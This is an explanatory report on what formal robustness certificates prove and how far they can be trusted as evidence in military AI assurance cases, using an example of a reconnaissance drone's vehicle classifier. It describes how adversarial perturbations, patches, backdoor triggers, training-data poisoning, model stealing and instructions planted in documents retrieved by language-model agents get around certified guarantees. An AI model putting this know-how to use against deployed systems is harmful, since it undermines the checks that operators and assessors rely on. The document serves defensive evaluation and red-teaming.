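# Narrow formal robustness guarantees in military assurance cases: added value or false confidence

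## What does a robustness certificate say, and what is an assurance case?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to one particular input, up to a stated size, can alter a machine-learning model's output. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. A developer can include certificates in an assurance case as evidence that a military AI system will withstand an enemy's interference. Researchers disagree about what this evidence is worth, because an enemy is not limited to the changes that the proof covers. Some think it strengthens the argument for fielding a system, while others worry that it creates false confidence, meaning more belief in the system's security than the evidence supports.

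### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet had correctly labelled as a panda. For each colour value in the picture, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then changed it in that direction by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon, although it looks the same as the original to a person. Each change is tiny, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and in a model that behaves almost linearly the small effects add up.

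Developers responded by training models on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a model that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on their own attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that figure applies only to that attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind. Some researchers turned to proofs to escape this cycle of new defences and stronger attacks.

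A proof about attacks has to start from a threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can change, know and want. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's internals, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. An attacker may want one particular wrong label or any wrong label. Most work on certificates assumes an attacker who can alter every input value at will, as long as the overall change stays under a size limit. Stickers on a stop sign, which Anderson and colleagues also discuss, fit that assumption poorly.

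An ℓp norm measures the size of a change. For a change δ with components δ₁ to δₙ, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single |δᵢ|. The two can differ greatly for the same change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value in the 224-by-224 picture moves by one step of 1/255, the ℓ∞ norm is about 0.004 and the ℓ2 norm is about 1.52. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a small ℓ∞ limit by the precision of the sensor, arguing that a classifier should not respond to differences that the camera or the file format would discard.

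### What the proof establishes

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the standard definition. A model F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

A robustness certificate is a proof that this condition holds at a given x. The certified radius is the largest change, measured in the stated norm, for which the proof holds. Because the condition applies to every x′ inside that limit, the proof holds regardless of how the attacker found x′ or what the attacker knew, and it covers attacks that nobody has yet invented. The certificate is also local, so a proof for one picture does not establish robustness for another.

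The condition for a certificate does not depend on the correct answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a certificate therefore establishes stability but not correctness. If a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every input. All of its outputs can be certified, even though its accuracy is poor.

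Brau and colleagues point out that a model may be very hard to deceive even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier's degree of robustness can always be proved, because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny.

### Two ways to obtain a certificate

An exact method would determine, for any model, input and ε, whether any allowed change alters the label. This problem is NP-complete for common neural networks, and exact methods have not scaled to large modern ones. Most practical methods therefore either prove that no allowed change alters the label or give no answer, and the lack of a proof does not show that an attack exists.

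Deterministic methods put bounds on the network's outputs. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take under an allowed change, then computes the resulting range for each value in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "tank" exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change can alter the label.

Lipschitz methods reach the same kind of result more directly. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the scores by at most L × d. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin m, no ℓ2 change smaller than m/(√2 × L) can change the label. With L = 1 and scores of 2.4 for "tank" and 1.4 for "truck", the certified radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L for most ordinary networks, but it is usually so large that the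 radius is close to zero. Designers therefore hold each layer to a constant of 1 and train the model to produce wide margins. Computing a certificate then requires only a single run of the network.

Such networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters and tested them on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best model for an ℓ2 radius of 1 labelled 41.0% of the images correctly, and 22.4% both correctly and with a certificate. A separate model, trained for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), reached 57.0% and 41.2% on the same two measures.

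Randomized smoothing works differently. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts it, together with Lipschitz networks, as the state of the art against ℓ2 changes. The developer adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs an existing network on every noisy copy, and takes the most frequent label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no ℓ2 change smaller than

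r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, so r = 0.25 × 3.29, or about 0.82.

The proof bounds how much an alteration could change the vote. Altering the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies by some distance s. Among all networks that label 95% of the original cloud "tank", the worst one for the defender has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For that network, the share of "tank" votes drops to Φ(1.645 − s/0.5), which reaches one half when s is 0.82. Every other network with the same original vote shares keeps at least that share of "tank" votes after the shift. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can prove a larger radius from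 the vote shares alone.

When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.82 lets an attacker move one value by about 210 of its 255 levels, or a hundred values by about 21 levels each. Moving every value in the 224-by-224 picture by one level is an ℓ2 change of 1.52, which the certificate does not cover, though hardly any viewer would notice it.

Smoothing certificates hold only with high probability, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and set pB to the remainder, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Their smoothed model labelled 57% of images correctly, and 37% correctly with a certificate at a radius of 1.0, well above what Hu and colleagues later obtained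 deterministically. The certificate covers only the smoothed model's vote, so the delivered system has no certificate if a supplier installs the bare network instead to save computing time.

### From single pictures to a fielded model

Suppose an army wants a reconnaissance drone to carry a model that labels vehicles in aerial pictures as tank, truck or civilian car. The model correctly labels 900 of the developer's 1,000 test pictures. Engineers then run a fixed set of attacks that change each picture by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, and 780 pictures keep their correct label. For 610 of the correctly labelled pictures, a certifier proves that no change within that limit can alter the label.

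The 78% is the model's empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a fixed set of attacks. The 61% is its certified accuracy, also called verified robust accuracy, which is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate at the stated radius. The share of test inputs on which no attack of that size could succeed lies between the two. The gap may narrow if a stronger attack lowers the 78% or a tighter certifier raises the 61%.

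Mangal and colleagues distinguish three stages of a model's lifecycle at which certification can take place, because a buyer gets something different at each.

Developers can build a certification method into a model's training objective. This makes later proofs easier to obtain, but the training alone doesn't prove anything about any image.

Before fielding, an evaluator runs the certifier over a test set and reports the certified accuracy, as with the drone's 61%. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker who stays inside the norm limit can push expected accuracy below the certified accuracy. The theorem assumes that the true label never changes within ε of a picture, that pictures with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the attacker starts from the same distribution of pictures that the evaluator sampled. For the drone, the last condition depends on the operational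 profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in real use. A figure of 61% from desert pictures therefore gives no lower bound on expected accuracy under attack in a woodland campaign.

During use, the system can run the certifier again on each input and, if it finds no proof, withhold the label or pass the picture to a person. If the check succeeds, the label is the same one the unaltered picture would have received, even if an attacker changed the picture within the limit. Some of the drone's mislabelled pictures may also pass, because the check tests only stability. Speed often decides whether this is practical. Mangal and colleagues cite methods for already trained networks that can take five minutes per input even on a small network, whereas a Lipschitz network produces the certificate in the same run as the label.

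### The assurance case

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* for the US Department of Defense, where several of them work in the office of the chief digital and AI officer. The paper defines an assurance case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that shows a claim is true. The top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its lifecycle. Developers break this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support or refute it.

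*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), says that assurance provides confidence but guarantees nothing. Dstl distinguishes evidence about how developers built a system from evidence about the finished product. A robustness certificate is the second kind. Dstl also asks evaluators to look for evidence against the system, and says that if they find none, they probably haven't looked hard enough. One way to look is to use a red team, a group with authority to attack the system as an adversary would. In assurance, a defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, or why its evidence might not support it.

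For the drone, the top claim might be that the model labels vehicles well enough for operators to use the labels as cues without unacceptable risk, in daylight and over the terrain and at the heights in its stated scope. Part of the case supporting it could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument from evidence to claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels ordinary pictures accurately | 900 of 1,000 test pictures correct | The test pictures match the operational profile | All the pictures come from one season |
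| Deliberate interference rarely changes a label | Certified accuracy of 61% at ℓ2 radius 0.5; a red team's report | Likely attacks resemble those that the proof and the red team covered | The enemy alters vehicles in a way that neither covered |
| Operators catch most remaining errors | Trials with operators | Trial conditions resemble real use | Under time pressure, operators stop checking |

The dispute about certificates is over whether "no ℓ2 change up to 0.5 alters these 610 labels" supports the claim about interference, that "an enemy will rarely alter a label". Nobody in the dispute doubts the mathematics.

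People with very different training read the result. An assessor checks whether the evidence supports the claims, and should know what a norm and a radius are. The program office, the military organisation that buys the system and is responsible for its cost, schedule and performance, needs to know whether the supplier has delivered what the contract required. A fielding authority decides whether forces may use the system. Its approval is an official certification, like an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and is very different from a robustness certificate. The operator may see no more than a line in a manual or a mark beside a label on a screen. Kapusta and colleagues want testers, operators and senior decision-makers to be able to see what justifies each claim.

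Mangal and colleagues defend certification by arguing that a model in a security-critical role must at least resist small ℓp changes to its input, and that a proof can establish this resistance while tests against known attacks cannot. They consider a certificate worth having even though real attackers can make changes it does not cover.

Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, answer that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They warn that a buyer who trusts the guarantee may see no need for other protection, so the certificate can leave the system less secure.

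## Which attacks does a certificate rule out?

A certificate rules out every attack that changes the input by no more than the certified radius, measured in the norm that the certifier used. Mangal and colleagues used this to derive a lower limit on a model's accuracy under attack. Cullen and colleagues proved that an input can have a valid certificate even if its label is wrong or an attacker has already altered it. Both results are correct, though they seem to conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker.

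### A lower limit on accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues describe an attacker as any rule, possibly involving chance, that takes an input x and adds a change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Let D be the distribution of inputs before the attack and D′ the distribution afterwards. VRA(F, D) is the certified accuracy that the model F would have on average over D, and Acc(F, D′) is its accuracy on the altered inputs. The theorem is that, for every attacker of this kind,

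VRA(F, D) ≤ Acc(F, D′).

The proof treats each input separately. Suppose the model correctly labels a picture "tank" and the certifier proves that the model's label is constant within radius ε. The model then still outputs "tank" after any change the attacker makes within that radius. The true label is also still "tank", because the theorem assumes that true labels stay constant within ε of every picture. The picture therefore counts as correct after the attack. Some pictures without a certificate may also be classified correctly after the attack, which can only raise the accuracy. Averaging over D gives the inequality.

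The theorem also assumes that pictures with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. If a tank picture and a truck picture were closer, some third picture would lie within ε of both and would need two true labels. Mangal and colleagues call the assumption mild and cite evidence that standard image sets satisfy it.

It can fail for small targets, though. Suppose a vehicle seen from high altitude covers eight pixels, which hold 24 colour values, and a tank and a truck on the same background differ by 0.2 in each value. The two pictures are then 0.2 × √24, or about 0.98, apart in ℓ2 norm, but a radius of 0.5 requires a distance of 1.0. No model could label both pictures correctly and have valid certificates for both at that radius, because it would have to label the picture halfway between them as both a tank and a truck. An evaluator would need to check the distances on the drone's own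 pictures, since a benchmark of large, centred objects is a poor guide to them.

### Certificates issued during use

Mangal and colleagues also prove the guarantee for a system that checks each picture during use. If no change up to ε alters the label of the received picture x, and the attacker changed the original picture x₀ by at most ε, then the proof covers x₀, so F(x) = F(x₀).

The attacker may still be able to make the check fail. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a failed check comes with no guarantee and that attackers can exploit this to make a system less useful. An attacker who cannot change the drone's label from "tank" to "truck" might still prevent it from applying the label "tank".

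For a Lipschitz network, extra certified radius equal to the size of the attack is enough to prevent this. Moving an input by ε shrinks its certified radius by at most ε, so a picture that starts with a certified radius of 2ε will still pass a check at ε after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, Hu and colleagues' best model had a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that radius. Against an attacker limited to 36/255, at least 68.6% of the test pictures would therefore still get a correct label that passes the check. For a further 13.1%, the model's label would stay correct, but the system might withhold it.

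### How a wrong label can have a certificate

Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate for x can accompany a correct or an incorrect label, so it does not show whether anyone has attacked x. Their constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, has an expected score of 0.75. With pA = 0.75, pB = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the randomized smoothing formula gives a certified radius of about 0.34 for every possible picture. If the constant label is "truck", every picture of a tank is labeled "truck" and still receives a certificate.

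An evaluator with a labelled test set would notice the problem at once because certified accuracy counts only correct labels. If 300 of 1,000 test pictures show trucks, the certified accuracy is 30%. During use there are no true labels to compare with, and every picture passes.

The same thing can happen to a model that does respond to its input. Suppose a simplified sensor produces one number, and a model classifies readings below 10 as "tank" and readings above 10 as "truck". A real tank gives a reading of 7, and the certifier checks a radius of 1 around it.

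- If the attacker can shift the reading by at most 1, it never gets above 8. The model answers "tank" and the check passes.
- A shift of 2.5 gives 9.5. The model still answers "tank", but the boundary is now within 1 of the reading, so the check fails.
- A shift of 4.5 gives 11.5. The model answers "truck", and the certifier correctly proves that no change up to 1 would alter that answer.

In the last case the proof is valid, but it now certifies the attacker's label. This doesn't contradict Mangal and colleagues, because a shift of 4.5 is outside the limit they assume. To change the label and still pass the check, an attacker has to move the input by more than ε. If the original input also had a certificate, the attacker has to move it by more than 2ε, since otherwise the point halfway between the original and altered inputs would be within ε of both and would need both labels. For the drone's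 610 certified pictures, which have a radius of 0.5, this means an ℓ2 change of more than 1.0.

Mangal and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the attacker starts from an ordinary input and stays within ε of it in the stated norm. Cullen and colleagues' result assumes nothing about the attacker, because it concerns what a defender can infer from an input x and its certificate alone. They accept that the label stays constant if the defender knows the attacker is bounded by ε. But they object that researchers usually describe the certified radius as a distance to the nearest adversarial example, which presumes that x is unaltered and correctly labelled. In a deployed system, the radius only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If an attacker has already altered the image, that nearest input may have the correct label.

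Altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them that searching inside the radius is pointless, and they recommend restricting certificates to people with trusted access to the model. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. That seems too strong if the defender has independent grounds for believing that the attacker's changes are small, though it is far from obvious that a military defender would.

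### What a radius of 0.5 covers

An attacker does not have to measure changes in the norm that the certifier chose. Cullen and colleagues give a conversion for this. If a certificate has radius rₚ in the ℓp norm and the input has d values, the largest radius it guarantees in the ℓq norm is

r_q = min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) × rₚ.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate therefore covers changes of only about a third of one grey level (1/255). An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so the certificate covers one-level changes to at most 16,256 values, about 11% of the total, and no alteration that changes every value.

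An ℓ∞ certificate can cover a large ℓ2 change and miss a much smaller one. A certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 covers a picture in which every value moves by four levels, an ℓ2 change of about 6.1, but not a picture in which a single value moves by five levels, an ℓ2 change of less than 0.02. Neither kind of certificate is simply stronger than the other, and a radius means little without the norm and the picture size.

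Visible changes to a small area are much further outside the limit. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers about 2% of the picture and contains 3,072 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, half the range from black to white, the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7, which is 55 times the certified radius. An even change across the whole patch could move each value by only about 2.3 levels and stay within the radius.

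Changes that barely alter a picture's meaning can also be large. Suppose the left half of a picture is dark and the right half is lighter by 0.5. Shifting the view sideways by one pixel changes one column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, by 0.5 each. The scene is the same, but the ℓ2 size of the change is about 13.0, which is 26 times the radius. Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover shifts and rotations. Some researchers handle rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixel values, as Mangal and colleagues describe. Such a proof is a separate certificate with its own threat model.

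These calculations do not show that the larger changes would alter the model's label. The label may well stay the same when somebody adds a patch or shifts the view, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that a chosen pattern later triggers a chosen label. If adding the pattern changes a picture by less than the certified radius, a certificate on the finished model guarantees that the picture's label won't change. A pattern such as the patch above is far too large for that guarantee to apply. Cullen and colleagues also mention model stealing, in which an attacker extracts proprietary information from the model. A certificate doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to change any label.

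### From the test set to the field

The lower limit on accuracy concerns the average over all inputs that the model might receive, whereas an evaluator can measure certified accuracy only on a sample. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality as a way to connect the two. If an evaluator draws n independent inputs and measures a certified accuracy of m, then with confidence 1 − α the true figure is at least

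m − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For a measured certified accuracy of 60% on 1,000 pictures, the amount to subtract at 95% confidence is √(2.996/2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. The test therefore supports a certified accuracy of at least about 56%. The drone's 61% similarly becomes about 57%.

Researchers often use far fewer pictures for randomized smoothing because each certificate takes a lot of computation. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically test on 500 pictures, which is 1% of the ImageNet validation set. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports certificates for 250 ImageNet pictures, each from a different category. With 250 independent pictures, a measured rate of 60% would support a claim of only about 52%. Errors in the smoothing certificates matter much less. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a test on 1,000 pictures should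 produce at most one false certificate on average.

Independence is easy to lose in aerial photography. Suppose the 1,000 pictures come from 20 flights, with 50 nearly identical frames from each. The test then provides little more information than 20 independent samples. With n = 20, the subtraction is about 27 points, so the same 60% supports a lower limit of only 33%.

All of these limits also depend on the sample resembling what the drone will see. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error by weighting each possible input by its probability in the operational profile. Certified accuracy needs the same weighting. If it is 75% on desert pictures and 30% on woodland pictures, a test set that is two-thirds desert and one-third woodland gives an overall figure of 60%. If the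 army then sends the drone to a region where 80% of the pictures show woodland and the rest show desert, the figure falls to 39%. Testing more pictures in the original proportions would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not reveal this drop.

Simulated pictures may not fill the gap. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a picture can look photo-realistic without being realistic in the ways that affect a model, so developers need a rigorous argument that simulation matches the field. They consider deterministic guarantees for a whole system infeasible because its environment is uncertain, so they argue for statistical ones, which bound the probability of error at a stated confidence level. Errors in the certifying software can also invalidate a result, and they mention floating-point problems in the constraint solvers that some verifiers use.

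### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

Hu and colleagues reported these results in January 2026 for their largest Lipschitz networks. Radii are in ℓ2 norm with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and all certificates are deterministic. A dash means they did not report a figure for that radius.

| Image set | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Certified at 72/255 (0.28) | Certified at 108/255 (0.42) | Certified at 1 |
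|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 categories | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, model trained for the smaller radius | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, model trained for the larger radius | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These were the best deterministic figures in their comparison with earlier methods. The two CIFAR results depend on extra training images from a generator. Without them, making the networks larger raised ordinary accuracy but eventually lowered certified accuracy. On ImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network had reached 14.2% at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues got 21.1% with a billion parameters, and doubling the size added only 1.3 points.

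The columns cover smaller changes than the percentages might suggest. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 values, as many as the patch described earlier. A change of 108/255 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by about two grey levels, and a change of 36/255 moves each by about two-thirds of a level. In a 224-by-224 picture, a change of 36/255 spread evenly moves each value by less than a tenth of a level.

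Certification considerably reduces accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. The best ImageNet network in the table labels 57.0% of them correctly, compared with 88.6% for the existing classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* starts from.

At a radius of 1, the ImageNet figure in the table is still below what randomized smoothing achieved in 2019. Later versions of smoothing add noise to the picture, use a diffusion model to remove as much of it as possible, and then have an existing classifier label the cleaned copy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces a remaining weakness to the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, which leave the classifier with pictures unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to tolerate those errors improved on the previous best results against ℓ2 changes on MNIST (handwritten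 digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Models without usable certificates

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which choose one label for a whole input. Other kinds of output need their own definitions of what must stay the same. In semantic segmentation, for example, a model labels every pixel, perhaps as road, tree or vehicle. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends Lipschitz certificates to this task, using a convolutional network as its baseline. Cullen and colleagues list early work on regression and reinforcement learning. They also list certificates for sequence classifiers, where the limit is on the number of edits rather than the distance between pixel values.

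A supplier that has already trained an ordinary network is mostly limited to randomized smoothing. The Lipschitz bound on such a network is rarely tight enough to be useful. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues wrote that methods that compute approximate bounds could handle up to 10,000 hidden neurons, when networks in real systems had millions. Mangal and colleagues reported the same year that no method for certifying a network after ordinary adversarial training had produced non-trivial ℓ2 results, even on the mid-sized networks used in an annual verification competition.

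Transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models, are a particular problem for Lipschitz methods. Their attention layers compare parts of the input by multiplying them together, then use the results to weight each part. If every value in the input doubles, the comparison scores quadruple. The output can therefore change ever faster as inputs grow, and no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have replaced the multiplication with a distance, but the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Their discussion concerns Lipschitz methods; smoothing can handle image transformers, such as the 88.6% classifier mentioned above.

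None of these methods provides a usable certificate for a language-model agent, a system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by looking up information and using software tools. Military interest in such agents is growing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Department of War's June 2026 launch of "Agent Network", a programme in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Several of the difficulties the paper identifies apply directly to defining a robustness certificate, although its review of 240 testing practices does not cover such certificates.

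A certificate starts from a known input x, but an agent chooses many of its own inputs through searches and calls to other software, so a tester cannot list them beforehand. An enemy can plant instructions in a document that the agent retrieves. Richard and colleagues point out that checking a document's format does not establish that its content is safe.

A certificate also needs a measure of change under which small changes do not alter the correct answer. In text, adding the word "not" to an order can reverse what a correct system should do. Mangal and colleagues assume constant true labels for pictures, but that assumption would fail here even for the smallest edit.

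The condition F(x′) = F(x) presupposes a fixed model that gives one answer per input. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that language models can answer the same input differently between runs, even with settings that users expect to remove all variation. In an agent, an early difference affects every later step. Agents may also keep memories between tasks, so their behaviour can change even when the software version doesn't.

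A developer could still certify an image classifier that supplies vehicle labels to an agent. The certificate would cover the labels within its radius, but not the agent's decisions based on them.

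## Would a military adversary attack inside the certified limits?

In March 2025, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, invited contractors to help its SABER programme build a red team for military vehicles and drones that rely on AI. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's briefing to those contractors, marks eight points in a typical system where an enemy could interfere. A certificate for small pixel changes offers some protection at four of them, under conditions that an enemy may not meet, and none at the other four.

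The entry points below are Bastian's. The answers about certificates follow from the definition of a certificate.

| Where the enemy interferes | What changes | Does a small-norm certificate cover it? | What evidence would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings that supply training data | The scenes that developers later photograph | No. The proof concerns the finished model | Records of where each picture came from; accuracy on independently collected pictures |
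| Sensor | What the camera records | Only if the picture stays within the radius of the one an undisturbed camera would have taken | Trials of the real sensor under interference; comparison with another type of sensor |
| Link from sensor to data store | Pictures in transit | Yes, within the radius, if the model then labels the picture. No, if developers train on it | Authentication of each picture from the camera onwards |
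| Database | Stored training pictures or their labels | No | Access logs; comparison with a protected copy |
| Model | The model's internal values | No. The certificate applies to the model that the evaluator examined | A check that the installed file matches the certified one |
| Feed to the running model | The pictures that the model receives, or whether it receives any | Yes, within the radius. No, if pictures are missing, late or substituted | Authentication with time stamps; trials with missing and outdated pictures |
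| Answers to an enemy's queries | Nothing in the input. The enemy learns about the model or its training data | No | Limits on queries; a red team's attempts to extract information |
| Scene in front of the fielded system | An object or pattern in view | Only if the picture changes by less than the radius, which a visible patch far exceeds | Physical trials; searches for hidden triggers |

If an enemy corrupts the training data before the evaluator runs the certifier, the certificates are still valid, but they apply to a corrupted model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that work on such attacks has been "overly focused on the model" when the surroundings, sensors and data links are also vulnerable.

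The table doesn't show how likely each route is. An enemy needs only one that works, and might use the same one every time.

### Tampering with a digital image feed

The usual threat model best fits a tampered image feed. An attacker needs access to the digital image to change every pixel value by a chosen tiny amount. Paint and stickers are not precise enough, because distance, angle and weather affect what the camera records. *Elytra* (2025), which proposes a defence for large vision models, also links small-change attacks to tampering inside the digital pipeline.

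An attacker who can rewrite every pixel value is not limited to small changes. They could replace a drone's picture of a tank with an old picture of a civilian car. The model would then label the car correctly, perhaps with a certificate, and the tank would go unreported. They could also repeat an earlier picture or cut the feed.

Authentication detects changes of any size. The camera computes a short code from the picture, the time and a secret key, and the receiver checks that the code matches. The match fails whether an attacker alters one pixel by one grey level or replaces the whole picture. The receiver can also detect a repeated picture from its time stamp and a missing one from a gap in the sequence.

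This protection covers pictures only after the camera computes the code, and only while the key stays secret. A relay that compresses video to save bandwidth changes the pixel values, so it has to check the old code and issue a new one. An attacker inside the relay could alter pictures between those two steps. A certificate might still help there if the attacker keeps the changes small.

The usual argument that an attacker would stay inside the limits is that small changes to the input are more likely to escape notice by people or filters. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that subtlety can help an attacker, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may be usable for longer before anyone detects it.

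An operator who watches the drone's video as well as reading its labels may stop trusting the feed if a civilian car suddenly appears where a tank stood a moment ago. An enemy that has spent months getting into a reconnaissance network would want to avoid that suspicion, and might prefer a change that only turns "tank" into "truck". An enemy that needs ten minutes to get a column across a bridge loses much less if somebody notices afterwards. If the drone sends only labels, the operator has no picture to compare them with.

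Even an attacker with good reason to be subtle may go beyond the certified radius. Camera noise with a standard deviation of one grey level is about three times the drone's certified radius of 0.5, and an operator could hardly see a deliberate change of that size. A filter that has only the received picture could not detect the change by its size either, because it has no clean original for comparison.

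The reply therefore holds only if a person or system checks the pictures independently, the attacker has something to lose if discovered, and the check catches changes not much larger than the radius. At a radius of 0.5, a person watching a screen would not catch such changes. An ℓ∞ certificate covering several grey levels would come closer to the limits of human sight, but would still not cover a slight shift of the whole view.

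Cullen and colleagues describe the size of the certified region as a reliable proxy for how easily defenders can detect an adversarial example and how much effort it takes the attacker. They reason that a larger radius forces the attacker to make a larger change. Elsewhere in the paper, they reject the radius as a measure of the attacker's effort because certificates can themselves guide an attack. For the drone, the extra effort is slight in any case.

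DARPA treats the value of stealth as an open question. When a prospective contractor asked whether attacks needed to be subtle, DARPA answered in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that every exercise would experiment with stealthiness. DARPA will also judge the red team by how its attacks affect the decisions of a person supervising the system.

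### Too weak and too strong

A common criticism of the norm-bounded attacker is that it is too weak, because real attackers do not face its limit on the size of changes, and also too strong, because it has complete control over every input value. Mangal and colleagues, who defend this threat model, summarise the criticism and trace it partly to Gilmer and colleagues.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker whose changes must be indistinguishable from the original, and they compared this assumption with what attackers can do in practice. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop or re-film it, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that leaves it working. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. They looked for a real system whose attackers face the assumed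 limit and found no compelling example.

An army that wants to hide its tanks is in much the same position as the malware author. The tanks still have to work, but their crews can paint them, cover them or park them under trees.

The enemy also chooses the scene, whereas in the papers that Gilmer and colleagues examined, the original picture is chosen at random. A commander decides where the tanks go and at what time of day, and can pick scenes that the model handles badly. Mangal and colleagues' lower limit on accuracy then no longer applies, even though nobody has altered a pixel.

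In what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and relies on the model's ordinary mistakes. The drone's model mislabels 100 of its 1,000 unaltered test pictures. If an enemy presents it with ten unrelated scenes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If robust training had cut the model's accuracy to 80%, the chance would be 89%.

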